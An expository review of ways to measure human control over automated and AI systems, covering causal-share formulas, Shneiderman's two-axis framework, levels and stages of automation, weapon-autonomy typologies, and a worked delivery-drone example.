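Two loan reviewers can have the same causal share even if one improves the decisions and the other makes them worse. Suppose the machine gets 1% of applications wrong, with as many mistaken approvals as mistaken rejections. One reviewer overrules exactly those mistakes, while the other overrules 1% of recommendations at random. Both follow the machine 99% of the time, so both have a causal share of about 0.08. But the first reviewer removes every error, and the second nearly doubles the error rate, to 1.98%.

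Douer and Meyer can reply that the operator in their weapon analysis is rational, so she goes against the machine only when her evidence justifies it. They add that the general formula doesn't require rationality, and that designers can recalculate the share for a different operator, such as one who overrates her own ability.

This answers the objection for the predicted share but not for the measured one, because the less accurate students' 46% includes many overrides they should not have made. Even a rational operator acts on evidence that contains errors, which is partly why her share is larger when both she and the machine are poor than when both are good.

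A measure based on usefulness would avoid the problem. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) defines the value of a signal as how much it could reduce expected loss if used optimally. A coin toss would have no value on this measure, while the excellent reviewer's judgement would have some value. But usefulness isn't control either, since a reviewer with terrible judgement and the last word could wreck the bank's lending, which takes a lot of control. Crediting noise is therefore a serious fault in a measure of good oversight, but a lesser one in a measure of power. It is still a fault in a measure of power because a tired reviewer who misreads a file hasn't used her power to decide anything.

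### Influence held in reserve

The causal share, like a count of vetoes, measures only the influence a person exercises by changing the outcome from what the machine would have produced. It doesn't measure influence she holds in reserve, when she agrees with the machine but would have overruled it had it been wrong. If the loan machine makes no mistakes for a month, a reviewer who reads every file and agrees scores 0, as does one who accepts every recommendation unread.

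*Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker* (Douer, Redlich and Meyer, 2019) describes a real case in an Israeli dairy. When a sensor shows that one of the 30 milk tanks is empty, the operator presses a button that flushes the tank with detergent. About once a month, a sensor fails and shows a full tank as empty, and flushing it ruins the milk. The operator can prevent this by walking to the tank, climbing a ladder and looking inside.

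Checking an alert is rarely worthwhile, because only about one in 4,000 is false. The operators estimated that their memory of whether a tank was empty was right 90% of the time. But after an alert, even if the operator thinks the tank still has milk in it, there is a 99.8% chance that it is empty. An unnecessary check costs 750 shekels in lost production, and a mistaken flush costs 5,040 on average. When an operator doubts an alert, flushing therefore has an expected cost of about 11 shekels, and checking about 748. Because the best policy is to obey every alert, Douer and colleagues calculate a causal share of exactly zero.

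The ladder is still there, though. With the same costs and the same memory, checking doubtful alerts would become worthwhile once about one alert in 60 was false. The operator's best policy would then include some checks, and his share would rise above zero. He would have no more power over the tanks than before, but he would have reason to use it more often.

The causal-share formula gives the human no credit for agreement because it attributes all the shared, or redundant, information to the machine. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (Riedl and Rosas, 2026) separates what two sources reveal about an outcome into a part unique to each, a redundant part that either provides, and a synergistic part that only the two together provide. If nothing else affects the outcome, the formula's numerator equals the human's unique part plus the synergistic part.

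One could equally reverse the formula and give the redundant part to the human. If a reviewer and a machine always reach the same verdict independently, the human's share is 0 under the original formula and the machine's share is 0 under the reversed one. The two shares therefore need not add up to 1, which is awkward for a measure that Douer and Meyer present as a way to divide responsibility between people and machines.

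*Measuring Human Contribution in AI-Assisted Content Generation* (2024) proposes another information measure, which divides the information that the human's input provides about a text by the total information in the text. If we applied it to loans, with this reviewer's own verdict as the input, she would get the maximum score of 1, because her verdict predicts every decision.

Influence in reserve depends on what would have happened in other circumstances, so a counterfactual measure seems to suit it better. Douer and Meyer considered one by Chockler and Halpern, which gives a person a score of 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of changes to the situation that would make her action decisive. A reviewer who makes the final decision is always decisive, so N is 0 and she scores 1, even if she never opens a file. Douer and Meyer rejected the measure for a different reason. It scores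 one known event, but a designer needs an average over events that haven't happened yet.

Qi, Schölkopf and Jin (2024), in *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration*, ask whether a bad outcome would also have occurred if people had made the decision without the AI. If not, they call the outcome avoidable and hold the AI responsible, together with whoever designed the mechanism for referring cases to a human. This comes closer to measuring reserve influence, but when a log records mostly agreement, we can't tell from it what the person would have decided alone. Even knowing that wouldn't tell us how well the person supervises a machine, since someone who judges well alone may supervise carelessly.

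Planting errors would reveal the difference between the two reviewers who always agreed with the loan machine. If a tester reversed 10% of its recommendations, half of them approvals and half rejections, the careful reviewer would overrule those and her share would rise to 0.47, while the other reviewer's would stay at 0. But the 0.47 depends partly on the tester's choice of 10%, so the proportion of planted errors that each reviewer catches would be easier to interpret.

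### Judging a single past event

An average share is little help to an investigator studying a single decision. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (Douer and Meyer, 2023) keeps the original formula for repeated use of a system and adds two measures for single events.

The first measures how much the person's own evidence contributed to the information behind the decision. It compares three sets of probabilities, based on the machine's verdict alone (S), the human's evidence alone (H) and the best combination of both (C). With D as a standard distance between probability distributions, the Jensen–Shannon distance,

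human share of the information = D(C, S) / [D(C, S) + D(C, H)].

In their example, the machine is somewhat more sensitive than the human. It reports a signal, such as a fault or a fraud, which alone puts the probability of a signal at 72%. The human's own reading strongly suggests there is no signal, and alone would put the probability at 1%. The best combination of the two gives 8%, much closer to the human's figure, so her share of the information is 79%.

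Although the machine is better on average, a rational person should overrule it in this case. The human's average share can therefore be low even when their evidence is decisive in a few decisions, and these may be the decisions for which the designers kept a human.

When the machine's verdict and the human's evidence lead to identical probabilities, she scores 50% on this measure. If she were scored on how often she departed from the machine, she would get zero for always agreeing with it. But this measure assumes that she combined the evidence in the best way, whether or not she did.

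The second measure rates how reasonable her action was, given what she knew. Let U be the expected value of the action she chose and U* that of the best available action:

reasonableness = e^U / e^U*.

In the example, rejecting the alert has an expected value of 7.6 and accepting it has an expected value of −8.4. Rejecting scores 1 and accepting scores almost 0. The signal turned out to be real, which should happen in 8% of such cases, but rejecting the alert was still reasonable.

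The score for the worse option depends on the units used for the payoffs. If the same payoffs were measured in tens instead of single units, the difference between the options would shrink from 16 to 1.6, and the reasonableness of accepting would rise from almost 0 to about 0.2, even though the options were the same. An investigator would have to justify the units before using any score between 0 and 1.

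### Stable, known probabilities

Calculating an average share requires knowing how often each combination of machine output and human action occurs, and those frequencies must stay the same over time. They may shift if the operator is learning or tired, or if a software update changes the machine.

Douer and Meyer acknowledge this and suggest calculating the share repeatedly to see whether it settles, and testing how much it changes under different assumptions. In 2023 they added that one can often restrict the calculation to a stable period. They also point out that rough figures may be enough. If the machine is clearly more than twice as sensitive as the operator, her predicted share is below 0.2 whatever the exact values, provided both weigh mistakes the same way.

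These replies work well for a factory inspector who makes hundreds of similar decisions a day, but they are less convincing for rare failures. If a machine makes a serious mistake once in 10,000 decisions, there is about a 90% chance that a log of 1,000 decisions contains none. Researchers can't learn from such a log how the operator handles a serious mistake, however stable the system is.

### The share and the level of automation

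The causal share agrees with the ten-level scale at both ends. It is 1 for a person who works without a machine and 0 for a person who cannot affect the action. At the levels in between, the share does not necessarily fall as the level rises.

The weapon analysis covers both an operator who must approve each shot (level 5) and one who can only veto it (level 6). The model gives them the same share because both receive the same information and make the final decision, and because it ignores time. It therefore predicts the same share for a two-second veto as for a two-minute one, although the measured share would probably be lower with two seconds.

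The human's share can even be higher at the higher level. In the laboratory, the students worked at level 4, where they were free to ignore the machine's suggestion. A less accurate student with an accurate machine had a predicted share of 12%. If an accurate student instead supervised the less accurate machine at level 6, with ample time to veto its decisions in either direction, that student's predicted share would be 87% by the same reasoning as for the weapon. This is the same share as the model predicted for that pairing at level 4.

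## Two axes: human control and automation rated separately

Levels of automation and the causal share both reduce a system to one number. Shneiderman's 2020 framework uses two separate ratings, one for how much the computer does automatically and one for how much control people have, so a designer can aim for a high rating on both. He concedes that his own earlier writing put human control and computer automation at opposite ends of a single line, on which a designer had to choose a point.

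### Four combinations

The table shows where Shneiderman places some familiar activities and devices.

| | Low automation | High automation |
|---|---|---|
| **High human control** | Riding a bicycle, playing the piano, baking | Digital cameras, elevators, home thermostats |
| **Low human control** | Clocks, mousetraps, land mines | Airbags, pacemakers, defensive weapons |

High human control combined with high automation is "often, but not always" the goal. An airbag needs high automation and low human control, because it would open too late to be useful if it waited for a person to decide. Playing the piano calls for high control and little automation, since people who play mostly want to do it themselves.

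A phone camera is his clearest example of a high rating on both axes. The user sees the picture before she takes it and chooses the framing, zoom and moment. The camera sets the aperture and focus and compensates for her shaking hands. If it focuses on a bush instead of the person behind it, she can correct the focus by touching the person on the screen.

An elevator passenger controls much less. She picks a floor, and the machinery selects which car to send, keeps the doors shut between floors and prevents a fall. But the floor is usually all she wants to choose, and firefighters can override the rest. Shneiderman thinks automation in surgical robots adds to human control, because surgeons can make more precise cuts in hard-to-reach organs.

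He also describes four designs for one device, a pump that gives painkillers to hospital patients:

- **Low control, low automation.** A drip delivers a fixed amount at regular times.
- **Low control, high automation.** A machine varies the dose using the time of day and readings from body sensors, which cannot detect how much pain the patient feels.
- **High control, low automation.** The patient squeezes a trigger for each dose. A lock prevents another dose for six to ten minutes and limits the total over a few hours.
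- **High control, high automation.** The patient squeezes a trigger to ask for more, and software chooses a safe dose from data about her and her illness.

Shneiderman rates the last two designs high on human control, but they give the patient different powers. With the simple trigger, she decides how much of the drug she gets, within the limits, whereas with the software she decides only when to ask. The software therefore gives her less control over the dose, though it may give her more control over her pain.

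### Too much of either

Shneiderman warns that a system can rate too high on either axis. His main case of excessive automation is the Boeing 737 MAX, whose software could push the plane's nose down. The software relied on a single sensor, and its designers believed it could not fail. Boeing left the software out of the manual and did not train pilots to override it, and 346 people died in two crashes.

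"Excessive automation" seems the wrong name for this fault. If Boeing had described the software to pilots and taught them how to switch it off, they would have had more control with the same amount of automation. The case therefore supports rating control and automation separately, but the system belongs among those with too little human control.

Excessive human control lets people make deadly mistakes. Shneiderman's remedies include ignition locks that test a driver's breath for alcohol, systems that stop train drivers from speeding through curves, and a lock that prevents pilots from reversing a jet engine's thrust before the plane has landed. These devices are sensible, but each adds automation by removing some human control, a trade-off that designers using the framework are supposed to stop assuming.

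### Able to act alone, or allowed to

Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues (2013), in *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"*, use a different pair of axes, self-sufficiency (what a machine can do unaided) and self-directedness (its freedom from outside control). Johnson and colleagues also distinguish these two properties.

Suppose a homeowner has two robot lawnmowers. One can mow the whole garden and avoid pets and flower beds, but she makes it wait for her approval before every strip, so it has high self-sufficiency and low self-directedness. The other cannot tell flowers from grass, but she leaves it running while she is at work, so it has low self-sufficiency and high self-directedness.

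Bradshaw and colleagues call the homeowner's treatment of the first mower under-reliance and her treatment of the second over-trust. Their real-world example of under-reliance is NASA's early Mars rovers, whose failure would have been so expensive that a large team of engineers micromanaged them and left much of their ability unused. Bradshaw and colleagues want designers to raise both qualities together but warn that a machine high on both can still cause trouble if the people working with it cannot tell what it is doing or why.

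The self-sufficiency and self-directedness axes measure different things from the axes of Shneiderman's graph. Self-sufficiency is what a machine could do, while automation is what it does. Self-directedness means freedom from outside control, so it is by definition the opposite of human control at the time. The lawnmowers show that a machine's ability and people's control over it can vary separately, but not that people keep control when the machine uses its ability.

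Shneiderman's later description of Mars rovers, in *Ensuring Human Control over AI-Infused Systems* (2022), is a better example of this. The rovers steer around obstacles and point their own antennas from minute to minute, while controllers on Earth decide where they go over the next few weeks and deal with equipment failures.

Researchers often confuse an AI agent's capability with its freedom from human control. Lassiter and Bent found that most evaluations of agents' autonomy rely on capability benchmarks, which measure something close to self-sufficiency. *The Autonomous Agency Scale* combines capability and freedom, with seven dimensions that include using tools, remembering earlier sessions and setting one's own objectives. A capable agent under close supervision could therefore get the same average score as a less capable one acting unsupervised.

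*Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) separates autonomy from "agency", which it defines by the range of tools an agent can use. An agent with few tools and no supervision has low agency and high autonomy, while one with many tools that keeps asking its user for feedback has high agency and low autonomy. This is a third pair of axes, because having many tools is different from using them well.

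### What "independent" could mean

Later papers often call Shneiderman's axes independent, including *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) and *Rethinking Generative AI Literacy* (2026), which applies the framework to training teachers. Shneiderman's 2020 paper refers to "decoupling" control from automation and argues that a system can have a lot of both. This is a weaker claim than independence, because some systems could have a lot of both even if more automation usually meant less human control.

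The word could also mean that the two ratings are uncorrelated across real systems, or that a designer can always change one without affecting the other. A few good examples cannot establish either claim, but they are enough to refute the strict inverse relation if the ratings are valid.

A review of Shneiderman's later book, HFES's *Book Review* (2022), describes his goal as the most automation that still allows the highest level of human supervisory control. This wording implies a limit beyond which more automation would reduce control. A clearer display and an automatic schedule could improve a badly designed thermostat on both axes at once. But once a design reaches the limit, the designer has to choose between more automation and more control. A single scale from human control to automation may therefore describe the best designs fairly well, even if it is wrong about most others.

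Some supporters of human-centred AI explicitly choose to give up autonomy to gain control. *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) recommends letting AI make low-risk decisions alone, but for surgical robots and autonomous weapons, where mistakes are worst, it recommends that AI only support a human who decides.

Sadeghian and Hassenzahl, in *On Autonomy and Meaning in Human-Automation Interaction*, think the framework does this generally. They argue that it never resolves the conflict between giving people control and having a machine that largely controls itself, and that it keeps machines controllable by limiting what they may do. They also object that it relies on people to supervise automation and occasionally step in. Canellas and Haga make much the same complaint about Level 2 cars.

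The point about supervision is more damaging. It applies to the control centre that Shneiderman also proposes for watching thousands of self-driving cars, though not to a thermostat or a camera, which needs no vigilant supervisor. The centre would have high nominal control, but its effective control would depend on whether its staff noticed the right car in time.

### Do the two ratings describe the same task?

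Even the camera may be a weaker example than it looks. Shneiderman told the technology publication TechTalks, in an article republished as The Next Web's *Why we need human-centered AI* (2022), that designers can combine high automation "for some tasks" with high human control for "creative and personal preference tasks". If the tasks differ, a critic can argue as follows:

1. The photographer controls the framing, the zoom and the moment, while the camera controls the aperture, colour balance and focus.
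2. The high rating for control therefore describes one group of tasks, and the high rating for automation describes another.
3. The inverse relation was always about a single task, as in Sheridan and Verplank's "single elemental decisive step".
4. Within each of the camera's tasks, whatever the machine does is something the person does not control.
5. So the camera is no exception to the inverse relation. Its two high ratings describe a division of labour.

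A little algebra shows how the division of labour could produce two high scores. Let aᵢ be the machine's share of task i, from 0 to 1, and suppose the person controls the rest, 1 − aᵢ. Automation A and human control C are weighted averages over all the tasks:

A = Σ wᵢaᵢ and C = Σ vᵢ(1 − aᵢ),

where the weights w add up to 1, and so do the weights v. If both averages use the same weights, then C = 1 − A, and the two axes collapse into one line. Both scores can be high only if the weights differ.

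Suppose an evaluator gives the technical settings 90% of the weight when rating automation, because the camera makes hundreds of small adjustments for every picture. She gives the choice of picture 90% of the weight when rating human control, because that is what photographers care about. The camera then scores 0.9 on both axes. If she had used the automation weights for both axes, its score for human control would have been 0.1.

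The critic's fourth step is the easiest to dispute. The camera focuses by itself, but the photographer can move the focus with one touch. She exercises less control over focus in most pictures than someone turning a focus ring by hand, but she may have just as much effective control. A person does not always have less power over a task because the machine does more of it.

Driving is another example. In *Shared control versus traded control in driving*, de Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink debate whether a driver and an automated system should take turns at a task or do it together. In a car with shared steering, a motor could nudge the wheel towards the middle of the lane while the driver steers. If she can easily overpower the motor, it can run for the whole journey and she can still steer wherever she could without it.

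So the objection is strongest against automation that the user cannot adjust. If a camera does not let the photographer change its colour balance, she has lost control of the colour balance when she takes the picture, even if she can point the camera freely.

### Control over ends

A defender can accept that the machine has taken over some tasks and reply that people care about controlling results. Someone who heats her house without a thermostat has complete control over the boiler, but the temperature drifts whenever she forgets to adjust the boiler. With a thermostat, she chooses 20 degrees and the machine switches the boiler on and off all day. She has less control over the boiler but more over the temperature, and she only wanted to control the boiler in order to control the temperature.

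This reply also answers the objection that the ratings describe different tasks. Keeping the room at 20 degrees is one task, in which she sets the goal and the machine does the work. If human control means determining the temperature, it has risen along with automation, so the strict inverse relation is false. The reply is also a reason for the unequal weights in the algebra, since what matters to a person need not be what takes the machine the most work.

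The word "control" can obscure the disagreement. *Exploring Collaboration Patterns and Strategies in Human-AI Co-creation* (2025) uses "agency" for starting with an intention and "control" for the means of carrying it out. In those terms, the thermostat makes its owner's agency more effective but reduces her control. Defining human control as the power to determine what a system does includes both, so evaluators still have to say which one they are rating.

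The main weakness of the reply is that almost any choice left to a human can be called a choice of ends. Suppose a commander orders a weapon to destroy the enemy vehicles in a valley, and the weapon decides which vehicles those are. A careless evaluator might give her a high rating for control because she chose the end, even though most people would want her to determine whether a particular vehicle is a tank or an ambulance.

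The same step can also be a means for one person and an end for another. A tourist may not care about aperture, but a portrait photographer who wants a blurred background does. An evaluator should therefore list the results people need to control before she looks at how the machine divides the work. It is then reasonable to measure control over ends, and the thermostat is a valid counterexample. Otherwise, a high rating may only mean that she approved of whatever the designer left to the user.

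Sadeghian and Hassenzahl raise a different worry with an imaginary typewriter that writes by itself. An author can edit its output until every word is as she wants it, but "editing is not writing". She keeps complete control over the finished text but loses the activity of writing. Shneiderman does not propose automating piano playing for the same reason.

### No agreed scoring rule

Neither axis has a unit. Shneiderman himself lists objective measures of control and autonomy, "tied to diverse tasks", as work still to do. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel report in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) that researchers have no standard way to measure an AI agent's autonomy.

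Without a rule, even the framework's own examples get inconsistent ratings. Shneiderman's paper puts anti-lock brakes and automatic transmissions among systems with high automation and low human control, but a few pages later it lists them among designs that support high levels of both. Each placement makes sense for a different task. A driver doesn't control the rapid pulses of an anti-lock brake, but she does control whether the car brakes, and the pulses help her keep her grip on the road.

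Surgical robots have the same problem. *AI Designed With Humans in Mind*, Angelique Taylor's *Issues in Science and Technology* review of Shneiderman's book, associates Da Vinci robotic surgery with high human control and low automation. That is reasonable if automation means making decisions, because the surgeon makes them, but less so if it includes all the computing that turns her hand movements into precise cuts.

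The largest attempt to apply the quadrants is *Human-Centred Learning Analytics and AI in Education* (Alfredo, Echeverria and colleagues, 2023), which sorted tutoring programs, dashboards that show teachers how students are doing, and other systems from 108 studies.

| | Low automation | High automation |
|---|---|---|
| **High human control** | 32% | 47% |
| **Low human control** | 12% | 10% |

From these rounded figures, about 82% of the highly automated systems had high human control, compared with 73% of the others. High control was thus slightly more common among highly automated systems, the opposite of the inverse relation. But the review covered only studies that involved teachers, students or other interested people, and the designers of those systems were probably more concerned about users' control than most.

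The definition of automation matters even more. Alfredo and colleagues judged it partly by the complexity of the technology and partly by how many stages of a decision the system supports. A dashboard that uses machine learning to identify struggling students can count as highly automated even if the teacher decides everything that happens next. So even if human control falls as more decisions are delegated to the system, such a table might not show it.

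Verbal definitions can be good enough if different people apply them in the same way. Alfredo and colleagues report agreement of 0.67 to 0.88 on which papers to include, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. These figures don't measure agreement about the quadrants, which the example of anti-lock brakes suggests may be harder to reach.

A tester could score the control axis by asking users to produce specific results and counting how many they achieve. For example, photographers could be asked to reproduce 20 pictures, including a silhouette, a blurred waterfall and a face in dim light. If they managed 12 with a fully automatic camera and 18 with one that let them override its settings, the second camera would give them more effective control over those results. The tester could rate automation separately by counting the adjustments each camera made itself.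 Someone would still have to choose the 20 pictures, but others could criticize that choice.

### Experiments that vary automation

Recent experiments have mostly measured how much control people feel they have. In *Do It For Me vs. Do It With Me* (2025), people used complicated software with two AI assistants, one that did the whole task automatically and one that gave step-by-step guidance and let them choose which steps to automate. Of the 20 participants, 11 found full automation "a gamble". Eighteen felt more in control with the guided assistant when working on spreadsheets, and 16 did when using the design program Figma.

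These results suggest that designers can't easily add automation without making people feel at least slightly less in control. They also fit Shneiderman's advice to let people choose how much automated help they want. The guided assistant gave more explanation as well as more choice, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference came from automation itself.

*The Impact of Automation on Risk-Taking* (2025) used a more precise rule to set four levels of automation in a balloon-inflating game, based on whether the player or the machine decided what to do, whether to do it and when. With no automation, the player could press any key to start inflating the balloon. With low automation, she had to press a particular letter, and with high automation, the balloon started inflating by itself at a random time. Players rated their sense of agency after each pump.

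This design scores both axes, but it builds in an inverse relation between them because each step up in automation removes a choice from the player. It can test whether people's feeling of control follows the choices they have. To test whether automation can rise without reducing control, an experiment would have to hold the player's choices constant while the machine did more of the work.

*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) comes closer to changing one thing at a time, using Bradshaw and colleagues' distinction. Its written scenarios vary an AI's self-directedness but keep its effectiveness and the complexity of its goals the same. This is easy in a story, but developers of real products often improve an agent's abilities before giving it more freedom, so researchers would need to separate the two.

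*A Model of Integrated Information Processing in Human-AI Interaction* (2026) tries to explain how the combination could work in practice. It calls Shneiderman's framework "programmatic" and offers a more detailed account of how information passes between person and machine. Alfredo and colleagues describe a version of the framework by Renz and Vladova that adds a third axis for trustworthiness, although how far a system deserves trust is a different question from how much control people have over it.

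## Many dimensions: control by function, phase and type

Shneiderman's graph has only two axes for a whole system, so anti-lock brakes appear in two places on it. Models with more dimensions divide the system into parts and give each part its own rating, which produces a profile. These models differ in what they divide, and some of their dimensions don't measure control.

### Four stages of a task

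*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) splits a task into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and doing it. A designer can automate each stage to a different degree, from fully manual to fully automatic.

Suppose a harbour can buy one of two programs. The first watches the radar, works out which ships might collide and warns the harbour master, who does everything else. The second leaves her to watch the radar, judge the risk and choose which ship to move, and then steers a tug to that ship by itself. A rater using a single scale could reasonably put both in the middle. In a four-stage profile, the first program's automation is high in the first two stages and low in the last two, while the second's is low in the first three and high in the last. The difference matters for safety. *Automation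 in Human-Machine Networks* reported that automation like the first program's typically doesn't make failures harder to handle.

The model replaces the single scale with four, one for each stage. On each scale, more automation still means less human control.

An inverse scale suits the later stages better than the earlier ones. If a machine decides which ship to move, the harbour master no longer makes that decision. But a thermal camera that finds ships she couldn't see in fog doesn't reduce her control over the harbour, and probably increases it. The ten levels also need rewriting for the early stages, because they are about options and approvals, and it is hard to say what a veto over a radar reading would be.

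### The task and its setting

A washing machine needs no help during a cycle, but few engineers would call it highly autonomous. Huang, Messina and Albus (2007), in *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework*, use this example to argue that a rating of human involvement isn't enough. Their framework came out of workshops that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology sponsored from 2003 for people who build and use unmanned vehicles. It has three axes:

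- **Human independence.** The measures include the share of mission time in which operators intervene, the share of the plan that people write in advance, and how general their instructions are.
- **Mission complexity.** This covers the number of subtasks, the precision they need, and how many vehicles must work together.
- **Environmental complexity.** This covers terrain, weather, obstacles, radio interference and so on.

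For the environment, Huang and colleagues propose a ratio:

environmental complexity = possible moves / moves that meet the goal.

The ratio of possible moves to moves that work is 1 in an empty field, where every move works. The ratio is 20 if only one heading in 20 takes a robot through a gap in a wall, and infinite if no move works. It ignores how hard a move is to carry out. A robot crossing a bridge may have only one possible move, which works, so the ratio is 1 whether the bridge is wide or barely wider than the robot. Huang and colleagues therefore add a rating for difficulty. A bridge 5% wider than the vehicle could count as "highly restrictive".

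Users can score each axis from 0 to 10. A remote-controlled vehicle scores 0 for human independence. A vehicle whose operators set strategic goals and interact with it 6% to 35% of the time scores about 7, and one that hardly ever interacts with people scores 10.

Human independence is another inverse scale, and it can mislead in the same way as Yanco and Drury's percentages. A vehicle scores higher if people assign it whole missions than if they work its motors directly. The vehicle is more independent in the first case, but the officer who chooses its missions doesn't necessarily have less control than the technician at the joystick.

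In weapons, the word "autonomy" has caused enough trouble that some specialists begin by taking it apart. Scharre and Horowitz (2015), in *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, observe that different writers' levels of autonomy rarely match, and that the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, had given up on levels altogether. They find three ideas behind the word:

- the relationship between person and machine, meaning whether the human is in, on or out of the loop;
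- the complexity of the machine, from a tripwire to a robot that teaches itself to walk;
- the function that the machine performs.

A land mine and a toaster both use simple mechanical switches, and both leave people out of the loop once someone has activated them. They differ in function, and so in how dangerous they are. Scharre and Horowitz conclude that calling a machine autonomous is meaningless without specifying which function it performs autonomously. For weapons, they list about ten functions, including tracking a target, selecting it, choosing when to fire and detonating. A designer who combined their list with the four stages would need about 40 ratings for one weapon.

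They call the three dimensions independent. This is right by definition, since a simple mine and a sophisticated missile can both be out of the loop. In practice, however, complexity may affect control. Nobody can predict the behaviour of the machines at the top of their complexity range directly from the code. A supervisor could have the same stop button for such a machine as for a simple one and find it much harder to know when to press it.

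The relationship dimension is also nominal. Scharre and Horowitz counted at least 30 countries with defensive weapons that can select and engage targets under human supervision. Armed forces use this supervised mode against attacks that come too fast for a person to respond to, so nobody can expect the supervisor to judge each shot.

### Levels of thought, plotted over time

The Joint Control Framework describes which part of a problem a person is dealing with at each moment. Lundberg and Johansson (2020), in *A framework for describing interaction between human operators*, and automated systems, built it for places such as air traffic control, where one person may work with several automated systems at once. It has six levels:

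| Level | What it concerns | How a person could intervene |
|---|---|---|
| 6. Frames | What kind of situation this is | Tell the system that a flight is an emergency |
| 5. Effects | Overall goals | Change the goals |
| 4. Values | Trade-offs | Change the priorities |
| 3. Generic | Typical plans and functions | Choose another type of plan |
| 2. Implementations | The plan for this particular case | Adjust how the system carries it out |
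| 1. Physical | Particular objects | Add or remove a drone |

An analyst draws the levels as six parallel lines, with time running from left to right, and marks on them the points where someone perceives something, decides or acts.

One of Lundberg and Johansson's cases is a prototype for managing heavy drone traffic over a city. The operator looks at a heat map, decides that congestion is too high, and sets a lower limit. The system then refuses to let some drones take off. All three of her points are on level 4, so she sees, decides and acts in the same terms. If she doubts the system's choice of drones, she can check the refused flights and overrule them one at a time, which takes her down to level 1.

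When the levels don't match, the operator still has the authority to reduce congestion, but using it takes more work. Without the heat map, she would see only individual drones and have to work out how congested the city was. If she had the map but could only give orders to individual drones, she would have to guess which ones to ground. These mismatches suggest that effective control may be lower than nominal control.

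The framework also allows for moments when the machine effectively controls the person. When a warning system tells a pilot to pull up because the ground is close, Lundberg and Johansson say that she has no real alternative to obeying. A four-stage profile would imply that she has a lot of control, because it would show manual action and a suggestion she is free to ignore.

The method produces a diagram, and the analyst still has to judge how much control it shows. Lundberg and Johansson had not measured how much time or skill the method takes, or tried it through a complete design cycle. In *Human Autonomy in Future Drone Traffic*, Lundberg, Arvola and Palmerius (2021) took it further into drone management, this time considering the operator's autonomy as well as the machine's. *Human-AI interaction in safety-critical network infrastructures* recommends combining it with a method for designing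 displays that make a system's limits visible, but notes that no general "cookbook" for such designs exists yet.

### Direct and indirect control

Firlej and Taeihagh divide direct control into three types and indirect control into two.

| Type | What it involves |
|---|---|
| Direct: in the loop | A person operates the system continuously |
| Direct: on the loop | The system operates, and a person can override it |
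| Direct: remote | A person does either of these from a distance |
| Indirect: by design | Tests, legal checks and technical safeguards make the system predictable and reliable |
| Indirect: by ethical code | People decide in advance how the system should act when harm is unavoidable |

They arrived at these types by reading policy documents and then looking for the detailed rules that put the policies into practice. On weapons, they started from the 2012 version of the Pentagon's directive. It first required that weapons let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment", which in practice meant legal review, testing and training. This requirement became control by design. The directive also required a weapon to stop or ask an operator if it couldn't finish an engagement in the intended time. This became the "finger on the button", a form of direct control. If there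 was an urgent military need, officials could waive everything except the legal review.

For cars, Firlej and Taeihagh started from the Department of Transportation's 2018 guidance and compared state laws. Some state laws didn't mention a human driver. Others, such as Illinois's, required one in the seat, while those of Florida and several other states did not. California allowed an empty car if the company linked it to a remote operator, who could be monitoring several cars. The remote type comes from that law, which also set design requirements, such as a two-way communication link.

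Control by ethical code has a weaker basis in the rules. The federal guidance recommended testing how cars handle imminent crashes but gave no principles for them to follow, and neither did the states. Firlej and Taeihagh included this type because developers will have to decide how cars should act in such crashes, with or without a regulator's guidance.

Their types are categories without degrees, and a system can have several at once. The typology also omits a step in control by design. Astronomers can predict an eclipse to the second but have no control over it. Similarly, testing a weapon until its behaviour is predictable gives people control only if someone can use the prediction, for example by refusing to deploy the weapon where it would do harm.

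### One delivery drone, two profiles

Suppose a drone carries a parcel across a city. It films the ground, picks a landing spot and sends one picture of the spot to a supervisor in an office, who is responsible for ten drones. It lands ten seconds later unless she cancels the landing. The company has programmed the drones to avoid flying over schools, as the city requires, and to land at an approved site if they lose their signal. If a drone is going to crash, it aims for a roof rather than a pavement.

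This is the four-stage profile:

| Stage | Automation | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | High | The drone chooses which picture to send |
| Analysing it | High | The software judges whether the spot is clear |
| Deciding | Medium | The supervisor has ten seconds to cancel |
| Acting | Full | The drone flies and lands itself |

On the ten-level scale, the drone would be at level 6. The profile also shows that the supervisor's veto depends on a picture the drone selected. If a toddler is standing just outside the frame, the supervisor has no reason to cancel. The company could fix this by sending live video and letting her control the view, without changing who decides or who flies.

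The profile cannot record the ban on flying over schools, because nobody gathers information or makes a decision about it during the flight. Yet the ban is the strongest control in the example, since it works even when the supervisor is asleep.

Under Firlej and Taeihagh's typology, the drone has remote on-the-loop control, control by design and control by ethical code. This profile includes the ban and the crash rule. It also raises the question of who has each kind of control, which here is divided among the city, the company's programmers and the supervisor. But the profile would be the same if the supervisor had only one second to cancel, or if the picture were blurred.

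Neither profile takes account of the other nine drones. Suppose the supervisor needs eight seconds to check a picture, and each drone lands about once every 15 minutes, at random. If another picture arrives less than six seconds after she starts checking one, she can't finish with it before that drone lands. The chance of this is

1 − e^(−9 × 6/900) ≈ 6%.

With 50 drones it would be about 28%, even before she had a backlog. The company could therefore make her supervision much worse without changing either profile. Lundberg and Johansson's notation would show the problem, because her decisions about different drones would overlap on the page.

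### Where the dimensions come from

The drone needed a second model because the first had no dimension for rules set in advance, and neither model had a dimension for workload. A third model might reveal another missing dimension. Nobody has a procedure for telling when a list of dimensions is complete. The existing lists also have very different origins.

The four stages come from a simple account of how people process information. Jamieson and Skraaning agree with David Kaber that models of this kind may not describe what operators do in complex systems, where results depend on more than information processing. If so, the stages could be easy to rate but divide the operator's work in the wrong places.

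Scharre and Horowitz's dimensions are three meanings of the word "autonomy", so they help clear up arguments but may not cover control. SIPRI's *Mapping development autonomy in weapon systems* likewise treats autonomy as "a three-dimensional concept". Lundberg and Johansson got their six levels by lining up three older theories. To make the lists match, they had to introduce splits, some of which they call tentative.

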